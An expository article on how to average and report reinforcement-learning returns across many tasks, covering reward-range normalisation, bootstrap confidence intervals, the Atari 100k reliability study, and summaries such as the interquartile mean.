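# Reporting reinforcement-learning returns across many sampled tasks: averages, bootstrap confidence intervals and unequal reward ranges

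## What is averaged: tasks, training runs, returns and reward ranges

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The program might play a video game for points, or steer a simulated robot that earns a small reward for each moment it stays upright. Researchers usually test such a program on many tasks, such as a suite of tens of games or an unlimited supply of generated mazes. They usually condense the results into one average with an error bar. Comparing two methods' averages is the standard evidence that one method beats the other.

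The average return and its error bar both depend on choices that are easy to miss. Returns are on very different scales in different tasks, so one or two tasks can largely determine a plain average. An error bar that accounts for random variation between training runs may not account for the random selection of tasks.

### Tasks, policies and returns

A task is one environment with its own dynamics and its own reward function. The usual mathematical form is the Markov decision process. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule for the probabilities of the next state and reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later reward count for less. A policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. A rollout is one episode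 played by a finished policy, and the return is the total reward in that episode:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the undiscounted return, such as a game score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a small maze with $\gamma = 0.99$, where the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. A policy that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps gets a return of about 0.84 to 0.86, which is close to the best possible.

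A training run trains one policy from start to finish, beginning from a fresh random start. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task produce different policies because the initial network weights and the experience each policy gathers differ. Patterson and colleagues compare the algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to a single rat, whose one run through a maze provides little information about the subspecies.

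Tasks often come from a task distribution, meaning a probability distribution or a generator that produces them. Even tasks from one generator can differ in reward range, the gap between the lowest and highest expected returns that any policy can achieve on a task. In MiniGrid, a family of small gridworlds, a success gives a return of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) and a failure gives 0. The highest possible return is therefore 0.55 if the shortest route uses half the step limit, and 0.91 if it uses a tenth. To account for this, *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each MiniGrid return by the best achievable reward in that environment. Reward ranges differ far more across unrelated tasks. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a return of 50 might be excellent on one task and poor on another.

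### One policy per task, or one policy for all of them

Many benchmarks train a separate policy for each task. In the Atari experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), one run means training the algorithm from scratch on each of 26 games. Each resulting policy plays only the game it was trained on, so the experiments test the learning algorithm.

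Other experiments train one general policy and test it on many tasks, often ones it has not trained on. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) does this with a dungeon game whose levels are generated from a random seed. Its agents train on a limited set of seeds and then play 100 held-out ones, and the gap between training and test scores is narrow only when they train on at least 1,000 seeds. Such experiments evaluate the policy itself, including how well it handles new tasks.

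Either way, the quantity that the reported average estimates is an expectation with three layers:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\,G(\tau,\omega,\xi)\,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task from the task distribution, $\omega$ is all the randomness in a training run, and $\xi$ is all the randomness in a rollout. If the suite is fixed and the claim concerns only those games, the outer expectation is the average over them. Each task has its own draws of $\omega$ when policies are trained separately, whereas a general policy has one draw of $\omega$ shared across all tasks.

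An experiment replaces the three expectations with finite averages, so its result is noisy in three ways: other tasks, other training runs or other rollouts would each have given a different number. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured these separately for small agents that search for a ball in gridworld maps. For general policies tested on $n$ tasks, with $m$ training runs and $k$ rollouts per run and task, the variance of the average is

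$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}\times\text{task}}}{mn}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{mnk}$$

The third term accounts for some runs happening to suit some tasks. The first term is needed only if the claim extends beyond the tasks tested. For example, a memory-free agent with 30 training runs and 64 maps succeeded on about 59% of episodes. The measured variances give a 95% margin of roughly ±2.7 percentage points for those 64 maps and ±7.9 for new maps from the same generator. More training runs would hardly reduce the wider margin, since nearly all of it comes from differences between maps.

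The formula's second term depends on the design. When every task has its own training runs, training luck averages out over tasks as well as over runs, and the term shrinks to $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/(mn)$. With a general policy, one unlucky training run can lower the scores on all the tasks together, and adding test tasks does not reduce that error.

Extra rollouts take less compute than other ways of reducing variance, but they often help the least. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, a 2021 case study in continuous control, found only minor gains from testing each of ten training runs on 100 episodes instead of ten. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a true 5-point gap between two agents takes 43 paired training runs with one evaluation per run, and still takes 36 with three evaluations per run.

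### The reward range as a hidden weight

Suppose that the lowest possible return on every task is 0 and the highest on task $i$ is $u_i$. The normalised score is then $s_i = G_i/u_i$, which runs from 0 to 1. Substituting $G_i = u_i s_i$ into the raw average gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i s_i \;=\; \bar{u}\sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

where $\bar u$ is the average maximum. So the raw average is an average of normalised scores after all, except that each task's weight is proportional to its maximum. Four tasks and two policies are enough to see how much this can matter.

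| Task | Maximum | Return of A | Return of B | Score of A | Score of B | Weight in raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 92.6% |
| Mean | 27 | 12 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | |

Policy A earns the maximum return on three tasks and a middling return on the fourth. Policy B earns nothing on the first three tasks and somewhat more than A on the fourth. B has the higher raw mean return (15 versus 12), but A has the higher mean normalised score (0.85 versus 0.15).

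Dividing the total return by the total available, 108, gives 48/108 = 0.44 for A and 60/108 = 0.56 for B. These are the raw means divided by 27, so although they look like normalised scores, they always rank policies on a common set of tasks in the same order as the raw means.

The mean of ratios (0.85 and 0.15) is the average share of the achievable reward that a policy collects on a task picked at random from this set. The ratio of totals (0.44 and 0.56) is the share of all available reward that a policy collects if it plays every task once. If rewards are in euros and one owner keeps the total, the ratio of totals is the right summary, and B earns more. If the 100 on task 4 only reflects how someone wrote the scoring function, nothing justifies giving that task 93% of the weight. Equal weights are also a choice, and a bad one when a task worth 100 matters a hundred times as much as a task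 worth 1.

If returns on task $i$ range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the normalised score for a return $G_i$ is $(G_i - l_i)/(u_i - l_i)$. The raw average return equals the average of the $l_i$, which is the same for every policy, plus the average of the scores after each is multiplied by its task's range, $u_i - l_i$. Experimenters often do not know the true extremes, so they substitute other reference points, such as the returns of a random policy and an expert.

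Such reversals occur in published results. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) lists returns on 14 tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Its normalised score sets a random policy's return to 0 and the benchmark's success threshold to 1. That threshold is 700 or 800 on most tasks but 12,000 on a reaching task, so reaching alone carries about 56% of the weight in a raw average. An earlier method, EZ-M, has a higher raw mean than the new method, EZ-IGP (962 against 941), but a lower normalised mean (0.754 against 0.787). The raw lead is also uncertain, because EZ-M's reaching scores varied so much over three training runs that this task alone adds a standard error of about 21 points to its raw mean, as large as the lead.

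*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, warned that average scores depend heavily on games such as Zaxxon, which alone made one of its five learning methods look dramatically superior. Some papers still pool raw scores, which can be harmless. *FERPO* (2026) pools unnormalised scores and gives every environment the same share, 1/22 each on the 22 tasks of the DeepMind Control suite. Returns on that suite lie between 0 and 1,000 on every task, so the raw pool is a normalised pool multiplied by 1,000. On a suite with unequal ranges, tasks with equal shares of the pool would still influence the mean unequally.

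### Shifting and rescaling a task's rewards

The reward function does not settle how much each task matters, because many different reward functions describe the same problem. Multiplying every reward in a task by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among the transformations that preserve optimal policies. Task 4 in the table could be rescaled to have a maximum return of 1, with A scoring 0.4 and B scoring 0.6. Its optimal policies would be the same, but the raw means would become 2.1 for A and 0.15 for B. Adding returns across tasks therefore requires a choice of relative scale that the separate tasks do not provide.

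This invariance holds for one task at a time. A general policy that cannot distinguish the tasks, or lacks the capacity to perform well on all of them, has to trade performance on some tasks for performance on others. The trade-off that maximizes the raw average changes when one task's rewards get larger.

In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises every policy's return by $c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = c/(1-\gamma)$, so the order of the policies doesn't change. The order also stays the same if every episode has a fixed length, but it can change when a policy can influence how long an episode lasts. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, where the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 1 makes every reward 0, so all policies are equally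 good. Adding 2 makes every reward +1, so the best policy is to never reach the goal.

A 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell covers the general case. It allows an extra reward of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any numerical function of the state. The constant shift is the special case where $\Phi$ equals $c/(\gamma-1)$ everywhere. For episodic tasks, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that whatever remains at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting $\Phi$ to 0 at every terminal state satisfies this condition. A nonzero constant $\Phi$ violates it whenever the agent's actions determine when the episode ends.

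Adding a constant to every reward can affect what an algorithm learns, even when it doesn't change how the policies rank. Naik and colleagues showed this by adding constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards of a queueing problem that never ends. Standard Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action, behaved very differently from one version to the next.

Subtracting a constant from the return after the rollout is over is a simpler matter. Let $b_i$ be any number for task $i$, and let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the two policies' returns:

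$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (A_i - b_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (B_i - b_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (A_i - B_i)$$

In the formula for a normalised score, the subtraction sets the zero point for each task. It never changes which policy has the higher mean, provided that both policies faced the same tasks, because the constants cancel. It can change which has the higher median, because a shift can change which task is in the middle. The division can change which policy has the higher mean. The differences between A and B in the table are 1, 2, 5 and −20, with a mean of −3. Dividing each by its task's maximum gives 1, 1, 1 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.7, which reverses the ranking.

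The subtraction still has to come before the division. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, criticise the common practice of dividing one algorithm's score directly by another's. That ratio can easily double or halve on a task with scores between 0 and 1, but it can hardly change on a task with scores between 1,000 and 1,001. They add that averages of such ratios can rank the algorithms differently depending on which algorithm is the denominator.

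### Confidence intervals and the basic bootstrap

An average from a finite experiment would differ if the experiment were repeated. A confidence interval gives a range around that average. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage, and it can be well below 95%.

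The bootstrap builds a confidence interval by treating the sample as if it were the population. For example, four training runs on one task might have normalised scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.5.

1. Draw four scores at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw. The result might be 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2.
2. Compute the mean of the draw, here 0.45.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times. Patterson and colleagues suggest 10,000.
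4. Sort the means and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The ends of what remains are the 95% interval.

Four scores give only 256 equally likely draws, few enough to compute the interval exactly. Five draws have a mean of 0.25 or less, and fifteen have a mean of 0.30 or less. Since 2.5% of 256 is 6.4, the lower end of the interval is 0.30, and by symmetry the upper end is 0.70.

That interval is too optimistic. The formula based on Student's t-distribution, which assumes roughly bell-shaped scores and adjusts for small samples, gives 0.09 to 0.91 for the same four runs. The bootstrap assumes less about the shape of the distribution, but it only resamples the observed scores, so it cannot include a score that no run produced. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this problem with DQN, a standard deep-learning agent, on a small navigation task where about one training run in twenty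 fails badly. A sample of ten runs contains no such failure about 60% of the time. In their example, the bootstrap and Student's t intervals from ten good runs both lay entirely above the true mean.

Intervals labeled "bootstrap" in a caption may also have been computed without resampling. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports "95% bootstrap confidence intervals" but defines them as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the four runs above, that formula would give 0.25 to 0.75.

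A confidence interval around the mean can be narrow even when individual runs score very differently. With enough runs, the interval's width shrinks towards zero, while the spread of the individual scores stays about the same. Someone who can train only one policy needs to know that spread. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, complain that the field often reports uncertainty about the mean but seldom evaluates how much one run differs from another.

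A bootstrap interval reflects only the sources of variation that are resampled. Resampling training runs within each task (the stratified bootstrap) gives a fixed-task interval, which takes the tasks as given. A task-sampling interval also accounts for the chance that other tasks could have been sampled, so it requires resampling the tasks too. In the example of policies A and B, there are 256 possible draws of four tasks with replacement. A has the higher raw mean in the 81 draws that leave out task 4, and B has the higher raw mean in the other 175.

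## The Atari 100k study: uncertainty from few training runs

The usual method for computing a confidence interval for a fixed set of tasks dates from 2021, when Agarwal and colleagues asked how much a published benchmark result would change if someone trained the same algorithms again. They chose Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits an algorithm to 100,000 steps per game, about two to three hours of play. Most published results on it used three or five training runs per game.

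The study trained five algorithms, DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR, 100 times on each game. All five build on an earlier Atari agent called Rainbow. DrQ was run in two versions because its published code took a random action 5% of the time during testing, instead of the standard 0.1%. Another 100 runs per game for DER brought the total to 18,200 runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of graphics-processor time.

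A run's score was its average return over 100 test episodes, normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and an average human scores 1. To simulate a laboratory with only a few runs, Agarwal and colleagues drew a few at random, with replacement, from the 100 runs and computed the benchmark's main summary score. They repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows the range of scores such a laboratory might have published.

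### How far the published medians strayed

Papers on Atari 100k usually averaged the runs on each game and reported the median of the 26 averages. From a larger sample of runs, Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew as many as each original paper had used, which was five for DER, OTR and DrQ, ten for SPR and 20 for CURL. The medians varied widely between draws, and the published medians were well above or below the average across draws. OTR's published median was higher than DER's, but the larger sample suggested that DER may be better. With five runs each, the 95% interval for SPR's gain over DrQ was −0.09 to 0.18.

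The sample median is biased as well as noisy, meaning that its expected value differs from the true median. Suppose a benchmark has three games. An algorithm always scores 0 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and it scores 0 or 1 with equal chance on the third. Its true averages are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.2. With three runs per game, there is a one-in-eight chance that every run on the third game scores 0, which makes the sample median 0. Otherwise it is 0.2, so the expected sample median is 0.175. Other arrangements of scores bias it upwards, so the bias may not cancel when comparing two algorithms.

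In the real data, SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03. This bias was more than a third of SPR's average improvement of 0.08 over the version of DrQ with standard settings.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a median on this benchmark needs 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that practitioners often consider plenty. They also compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had inflated by a known percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement by comparing medians took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Without any inflation, two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20%.

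Fixing the random seeds doesn't remove this variation. Two sets of 100 DER runs used the same seeds, but their scores were only weakly correlated because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. Even if they were, fixing a seed would only reproduce one result, which might be lucky or unlucky.

### How taking a maximum inflates a score

Results differed between papers partly because the scoring procedures differed. It is safer to score a policy at the end of training, but CURL's published results used the best of ten evaluations made during training. SUNRISE, another method tested on Atari 100k, used the best of eight hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate) for each game, with three runs per setting.

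The highest of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value. With ten independent measurements and normally distributed errors, the overestimate averages 1.54 standard deviations. Evaluations within one training run are correlated, so the highest of them overestimates by less. SUNRISE's procedure reduces the error by averaging three runs per setting before taking the maximum. Even so, if all eight settings were equally good, the highest average would exceed the true value by about 0.8 of a single run's standard deviation.

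Agarwal and colleagues applied both procedures to DER. DER scored far above CURL's published result when they evaluated it the way CURL had been evaluated. To apply SUNRISE's procedure, they gave DER a hyperparameter that had no effect and took the best result from its eight settings. This reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER.

Training ten policies and keeping the best one is a legitimate procedure, but it is a different algorithm from training one policy, and it requires ten times as much training. The maximum score over ten runs is a single observation of that algorithm's performance. Estimating its performance takes several independent batches of ten runs, with new evaluations of the best policy from each batch.

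### The stratified bootstrap over runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommended a stratified bootstrap confidence interval for experiments limited to three to ten runs. The input is a table of normalised scores $s_{ij}$, where $i$ is the task (out of $n$) and $j$ is the run (out of $m$).

1. For the first task, draw $m$ of its scores at random with replacement.
2. Do the same for every other task, with a separate draw each time.
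3. Compute the chosen summary, such as the mean, from the $nm$ drawn scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times (50,000 in the study) and take the middle 95% of the results, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

Each repetition includes exactly $m$ scores from every game, so it cannot leave out the hard ones. For benchmarks with only one or two runs per game, the same study resampled the games as well as the runs, so those intervals also reflect variation in the choice of games.

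The separate draws in step 2 suit experiments that train a new policy for each game. If each run instead trains one policy for all the tasks, the same training luck affects all of that run's scores. Separate draws would ignore this connection and make the interval too narrow. Drawing whole runs, with each run's scores on all the tasks kept together, avoids the problem.

A comparison of two algorithms needs an interval for the difference between their summary scores, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the data give good evidence of a difference. In the Atari study, the five-run interval for the gain in median score of DrQ with standard settings over DER was 0.01 to 0.21, which just excludes zero.

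### Four kinds of interval and their coverage

The repetitions produce a list of resampled values, and there is more than one way to turn that list into an interval. Suppose the original estimate is 0.50 and the middle 95% of the resampled values runs from 0.40 to 0.70.

- The **percentile interval** uses those two ends directly: 0.40 to 0.70.
- The **basic interval** reflects them around the estimate, giving 0.30 to 0.60. The reasoning is that if resampled values overshoot the estimate by up to 0.20, the estimate may have overshot the true value by as much.
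- The **bias-corrected interval** moves the cut-off points according to how many resampled values lie below the estimate. If 40% do, it uses the values at 0.7% and 92.7% instead of those at 2.5% and 97.5%.
- The **BCa interval**, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", also adjusts for skewness.

BCa is usually preferred on theoretical grounds. Agarwal and colleagues tested which kind of interval worked best in practice. They treated the value from all 200 DER runs per game as the true value, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, computed each kind of interval, and counted how many contained that value. The percentile interval had the best coverage while staying narrow. The bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs, but with ten the percentile interval performed well for both the median and the interquartile mean (defined below).

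The evidence comes from one algorithm on one benchmark, and the coverage check is less reliable at large sample sizes because the smaller sets were drawn without replacement from the same 200 runs that supplied the reference average. A set of 100 runs makes up half of the data behind that reference, so its average typically differs from the reference by only about 0.7 times as much as the average of 100 new runs would differ from the true average. This probably explains why measured coverage sometimes exceeded 95% with 50 or more runs.

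Bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow because resampled scores vary only as much as the observed ones, and the variance of $m$ observed scores around their own average is, on average, only $(m-1)/m$ of the true variance. For a mean over many games, none of which dominates, the bootstrap's standard error with three runs is therefore about $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82, of what it should be. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true mean about 89% of the time, compared with 92% for five runs and 94% for ten. A laboratory with three runs could compensate by computing a nominal 98.4% interval.

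*Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) still reports percentile intervals from three runs on each of 56 Atari games, using 50,000 bootstrap repetitions. The extra repetitions make the calculation more precise, but they can't correct the underestimate of variance that comes from having only three scores.

Intervals for single games are much worse because they don't average across games. With three runs there are 27 equally likely draws, of which one contains only the lowest score and another only the highest. Each makes up 3.7% of the draws, more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the percentile interval runs from the lowest observed score to the highest. It misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. For continuously varying scores, this happens at least a quarter of the time, so coverage cannot exceed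 75%. In the DER data, Agarwal and colleagues found that single-game intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs to approach 95% coverage, and many games fell short even with 30.

Similar problems appear outside Atari. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, trained each method 20 times on eight tasks. The typical 95% margin of error was about 90% of the mean with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks the three-run interval was narrower than the 20-run interval, because the first few runs happened to give similar results.

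The preference for percentile intervals doesn't hold in every setting. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) measured how often confidence intervals contained the true mean overlap between computer-drawn and reference outlines in medical images. With ten images, bootstrap intervals did so 88% to 89% of the time, against 92.5% for the Student's t interval. BCa often had better coverage than the percentile interval for means of small, skewed samples, although the percentile interval was reliable across a wider range of conditions. A sample of ten images is more like ten runs on one game than 260 runs spread over 26 games.

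Resampling the wrong source of variation can distort a bootstrap confidence interval more than choosing the wrong formula. In a simulation of computer-use agents, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found 17% coverage when the bootstrap resampled only rollouts and 95% when it resampled every level.

### Six ways to summarise the scores

A confidence interval is computed for a particular summary of the results. Agarwal and colleagues discussed two summaries that were already common, the mean and the median, and recommended four others.

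The **mean** is the average of all the scores:

$$\text{Mean}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{ij}$$

It uses every score but ignores how they are spread, so one game with enormous scores can hide failure on many others.

The **median** in this literature is the median of the task averages:

$$\text{Median}=\operatorname{median}(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_n),\qquad \bar s_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s_{ij}$$

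The median depends on how the tasks rank by average score and on the size of at most two of those averages. It may not change even if the scores on nearly half the games are zero.

The **interquartile mean (IQM)** pools all the runs on all the tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If $s_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th lowest score and $nm$ is divisible by 4,

$$\text{IQM}=\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{r=nm/4+1}^{3nm/4}s_{(r)}$$

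It ignores how bad the worst quarter is and how good the best quarter is.

The **optimality gap** is the average shortfall from a target, usually a normalised score of 1:

$$\text{Gap}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max(0,\,1-s_{ij})$$

A lower gap is better, and scores above the target do not reduce it further. When no score can exceed 1, the gap equals 1 minus the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean.

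A **performance profile** is a curve showing the share of scores above each possible threshold $\tau$:

$$F(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of scores } s_{ij}>\tau}{nm}$$

A performance profile keeps the whole distribution of scores but discards which task each score came from. An algorithm ranks higher if its curve is higher everywhere, but if two curves cross, the profile gives no overall ranking.

The **probability of improvement** is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task:

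$$P(X>Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i>Y_i)$$

The estimate of each term is the fraction of all pairings of a run of X with a run of Y on the task in which X scores higher, counting a tie as half a win. The size of each win has no effect, so a uniform 1% improvement can score the same as a uniform 100% improvement.

A small invented example shows how these summaries can pull apart. Two algorithms each have three runs on four games.

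| Game | Scores of X | Scores of Y | Average of X | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

X's IQM leaves out the three lowest of its 12 scores (all zeros) and the three highest (4, 5 and 6). The remaining scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.75. X wins 1.5 of the nine comparisons on the first game, 4 on the second, 7 on the third and all 9 on the fourth, so its probability of improvement is 21.5 out of 36, or 0.60.

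| Summary | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.63 | 1.00 | X |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.70 | Y |
| IQM | 0.75 | 0.72 | X |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.25 | Y |
| Share of scores above 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Y |
| Share of scores above 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | X |
| Probability of beating the other | 0.60 | 0.40 | X |

X has the higher IQM because the calculation discards its three failed runs. Its IQM would still be 0.75 if those runs had each scored anything up to 0.6 instead of zero.

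### Disputes about the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues favoured the IQM because it gives narrow intervals without letting a few extreme scores dominate. It is also much less biased than the median. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 and the expected IQM by 0.006. The IQM's trimming helps when distributions have long tails, but it makes estimates less precise than the ordinary mean when scores are bell-shaped.

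Patterson and colleagues object that the low scores the IQM discards may be the most important part of the result. In their experiments, some DQN agents flew off into space in a lunar-landing task, while others learned to jump off a cliff in every episode. These failures are part of the algorithm's behavior, and removing them makes it look more dependable than it is. They accept the IQM for its intended use, collections of games, where trivial and nearly impossible games can distort an average. Trimming does the most harm in safety tests, where finding rare failures may be the whole purpose.

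Even across a collection, trimming often removes whole games. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) lists the average score of four well-known agents on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k. Boxing (6.35) and Krull (5.33) have the highest scores, and Private Eye (0.032) and Seaquest (0.014) have the lowest. The mean of the 26 values is 1.10, which sounds superhuman, but Boxing and Krull contribute 0.45 of it. The median is 0.67. Dropping six games at each end and averaging the rest gives 0.65. This trimmed mean describes the middle games fairly, but an agent could make large gains on Seaquest without changing it.

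Lim and colleagues propose splitting the games into 13 on which those agents do well and 13 on which they do badly, then combining the two averages $a$ and $b$ into their harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, which falls sharply if either average is low. One leading agent with an overall mean of 1.46 scored 21 times as high on the first half as on the second. Some of that gap comes from splitting the games by how well similar agents had scored. The four agents used for the split scored about 11 times as high on the first half. But the leading agent's ratio is nearly twice that, and its mean, median and IQM do not show the gap.

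Agarwal and colleagues had already suggested examining low scores with the optimality gap, which counts every shortfall from the target, and the mean of the worst 25% of runs. A paper that gives only the IQM omits both.

Disagreement between summaries is therefore expected and can be informative. *SUN* (2026), which tests exploration methods in simulated mazes, reports that one variant ranks second by IQM but fifth by median. Some of that variant's runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes, and the IQM excludes those runs. The top-ranked method came first by all four of the paper's summaries, so its lead did not depend on which summary was used. Choosing a summary after seeing the results would let authors pick the ranking they prefer, which is a good reason to choose in advance and publish every run's score.

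The IQM pools individual runs, so it depends on how much they vary as well as on each task's expected return. Two algorithms with identical expected returns on every game can therefore have different IQMs. Burushkina and Thomas (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean*, formally define the IQM as a property of a distribution, whereas earlier work had mostly treated it as something to calculate from a sample. They point out that the usual percentile bootstrap does not guarantee coverage, and they derive intervals for the IQM that do.

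### How widely researchers use these methods

Burushkina and Thomas describe the IQM as increasingly common in reinforcement learning, usually with a percentile bootstrap confidence interval. Free software has helped it spread. Google's *RLiable* (2021) announced a Python library that computes the intervals and summaries. Antonin Raffin's *Rliable*, an illustrated guide to them, describes how he and his colleagues added basic support for them to RL Baselines3 Zoo, a popular training framework.

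Recent Atari papers follow the recipe closely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the IQM with a 95% stratified bootstrap interval as its main measure. It tests agents on modified versions of games and averages each game's versions first, so that games with many versions don't count for more. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports an IQM of 0.96 on Atari 100k for its new method, MeanQ-BBF, which is 14% higher than the 0.84 for the earlier BBF, though MeanQ-BBF wins on only 15 of the 26 games.

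Researchers also use these methods in offline learning, where a policy learns from recorded data without acting in the environment. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, use the IQM and the optimality gap to compare ten algorithms on 114 datasets. On 49 of those datasets, they also ran the original implementations with their published hyperparameters. BCQ outperformed IQL with those settings, but IQL did better on both measures after thorough tuning. An interval over training runs cannot reveal such a reversal, because every resampled run uses the same settings.

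### What reliable benchmarking costs

Ten runs per game may be enough for a decent interval around one algorithm's score, but ranking several algorithms is harder. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured how much harder, using eight algorithms and 14 small, fast environments, such as gridworlds and balancing a pole on a cart. They ran every algorithm about 334,000 times on every environment and treated those results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, and computed percentile bootstrap intervals.

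They counted an experiment as a success only if the intervals for all eight algorithms contained the true values, and they required success in 95% of experiments. To allow for the many chances of error, they divided the permitted 5% error rate by 8 × 14, which gave each algorithm's interval a nominal confidence of about 99.96%. The intervals still failed too often at small sample sizes when the environments were weighted equally. They conclude in the main text that at least 100 runs are necessary, although a figure caption gives 50 for equal weights.

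If returns followed a bell curve, intervals that wide would almost never miss the true value. The failures at 10 and 25 runs therefore suggest skewed returns, like those of DQN on the navigation task. The normalisation may contribute too, since it divides each algorithm's performance by an estimate of another's.

Jordan and colleagues also tried adversarially chosen weights, which prevent any algorithm from ranking first merely because the weights suit it. The resulting intervals were reliable at smaller sample sizes, but only because they were wide. At 100 runs they averaged about 0.18 wide, compared with 0.15 for equal weights, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Both widths reflect the strict confidence level, and an ordinary 95% interval for a single algorithm would be a little over half as wide.

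Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs when the top algorithms performed similarly. Using more environments reduced the uncertainty. Comparing fewer algorithms also reduced it, unless the remaining ones performed similarly. Many influential papers had used one, three or five runs. Jordan and colleagues estimate that trustworthy intervals would require at least 20 to 50 times as much computation, which is not feasible when one run takes hours or days.

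The figures of 10 and 100 runs conflict less than they appear to, because the two groups tested different things. Agarwal and colleagues checked intervals for one algorithm at a time, averaged over 26 games, and preferred a summary that discards extreme runs. Jordan and colleagues required eight intervals to be correct at the same time, and used the mean because they wanted bad runs to count. A rough estimate of typical performance therefore needs far fewer runs than a dependable ranking that includes failures.

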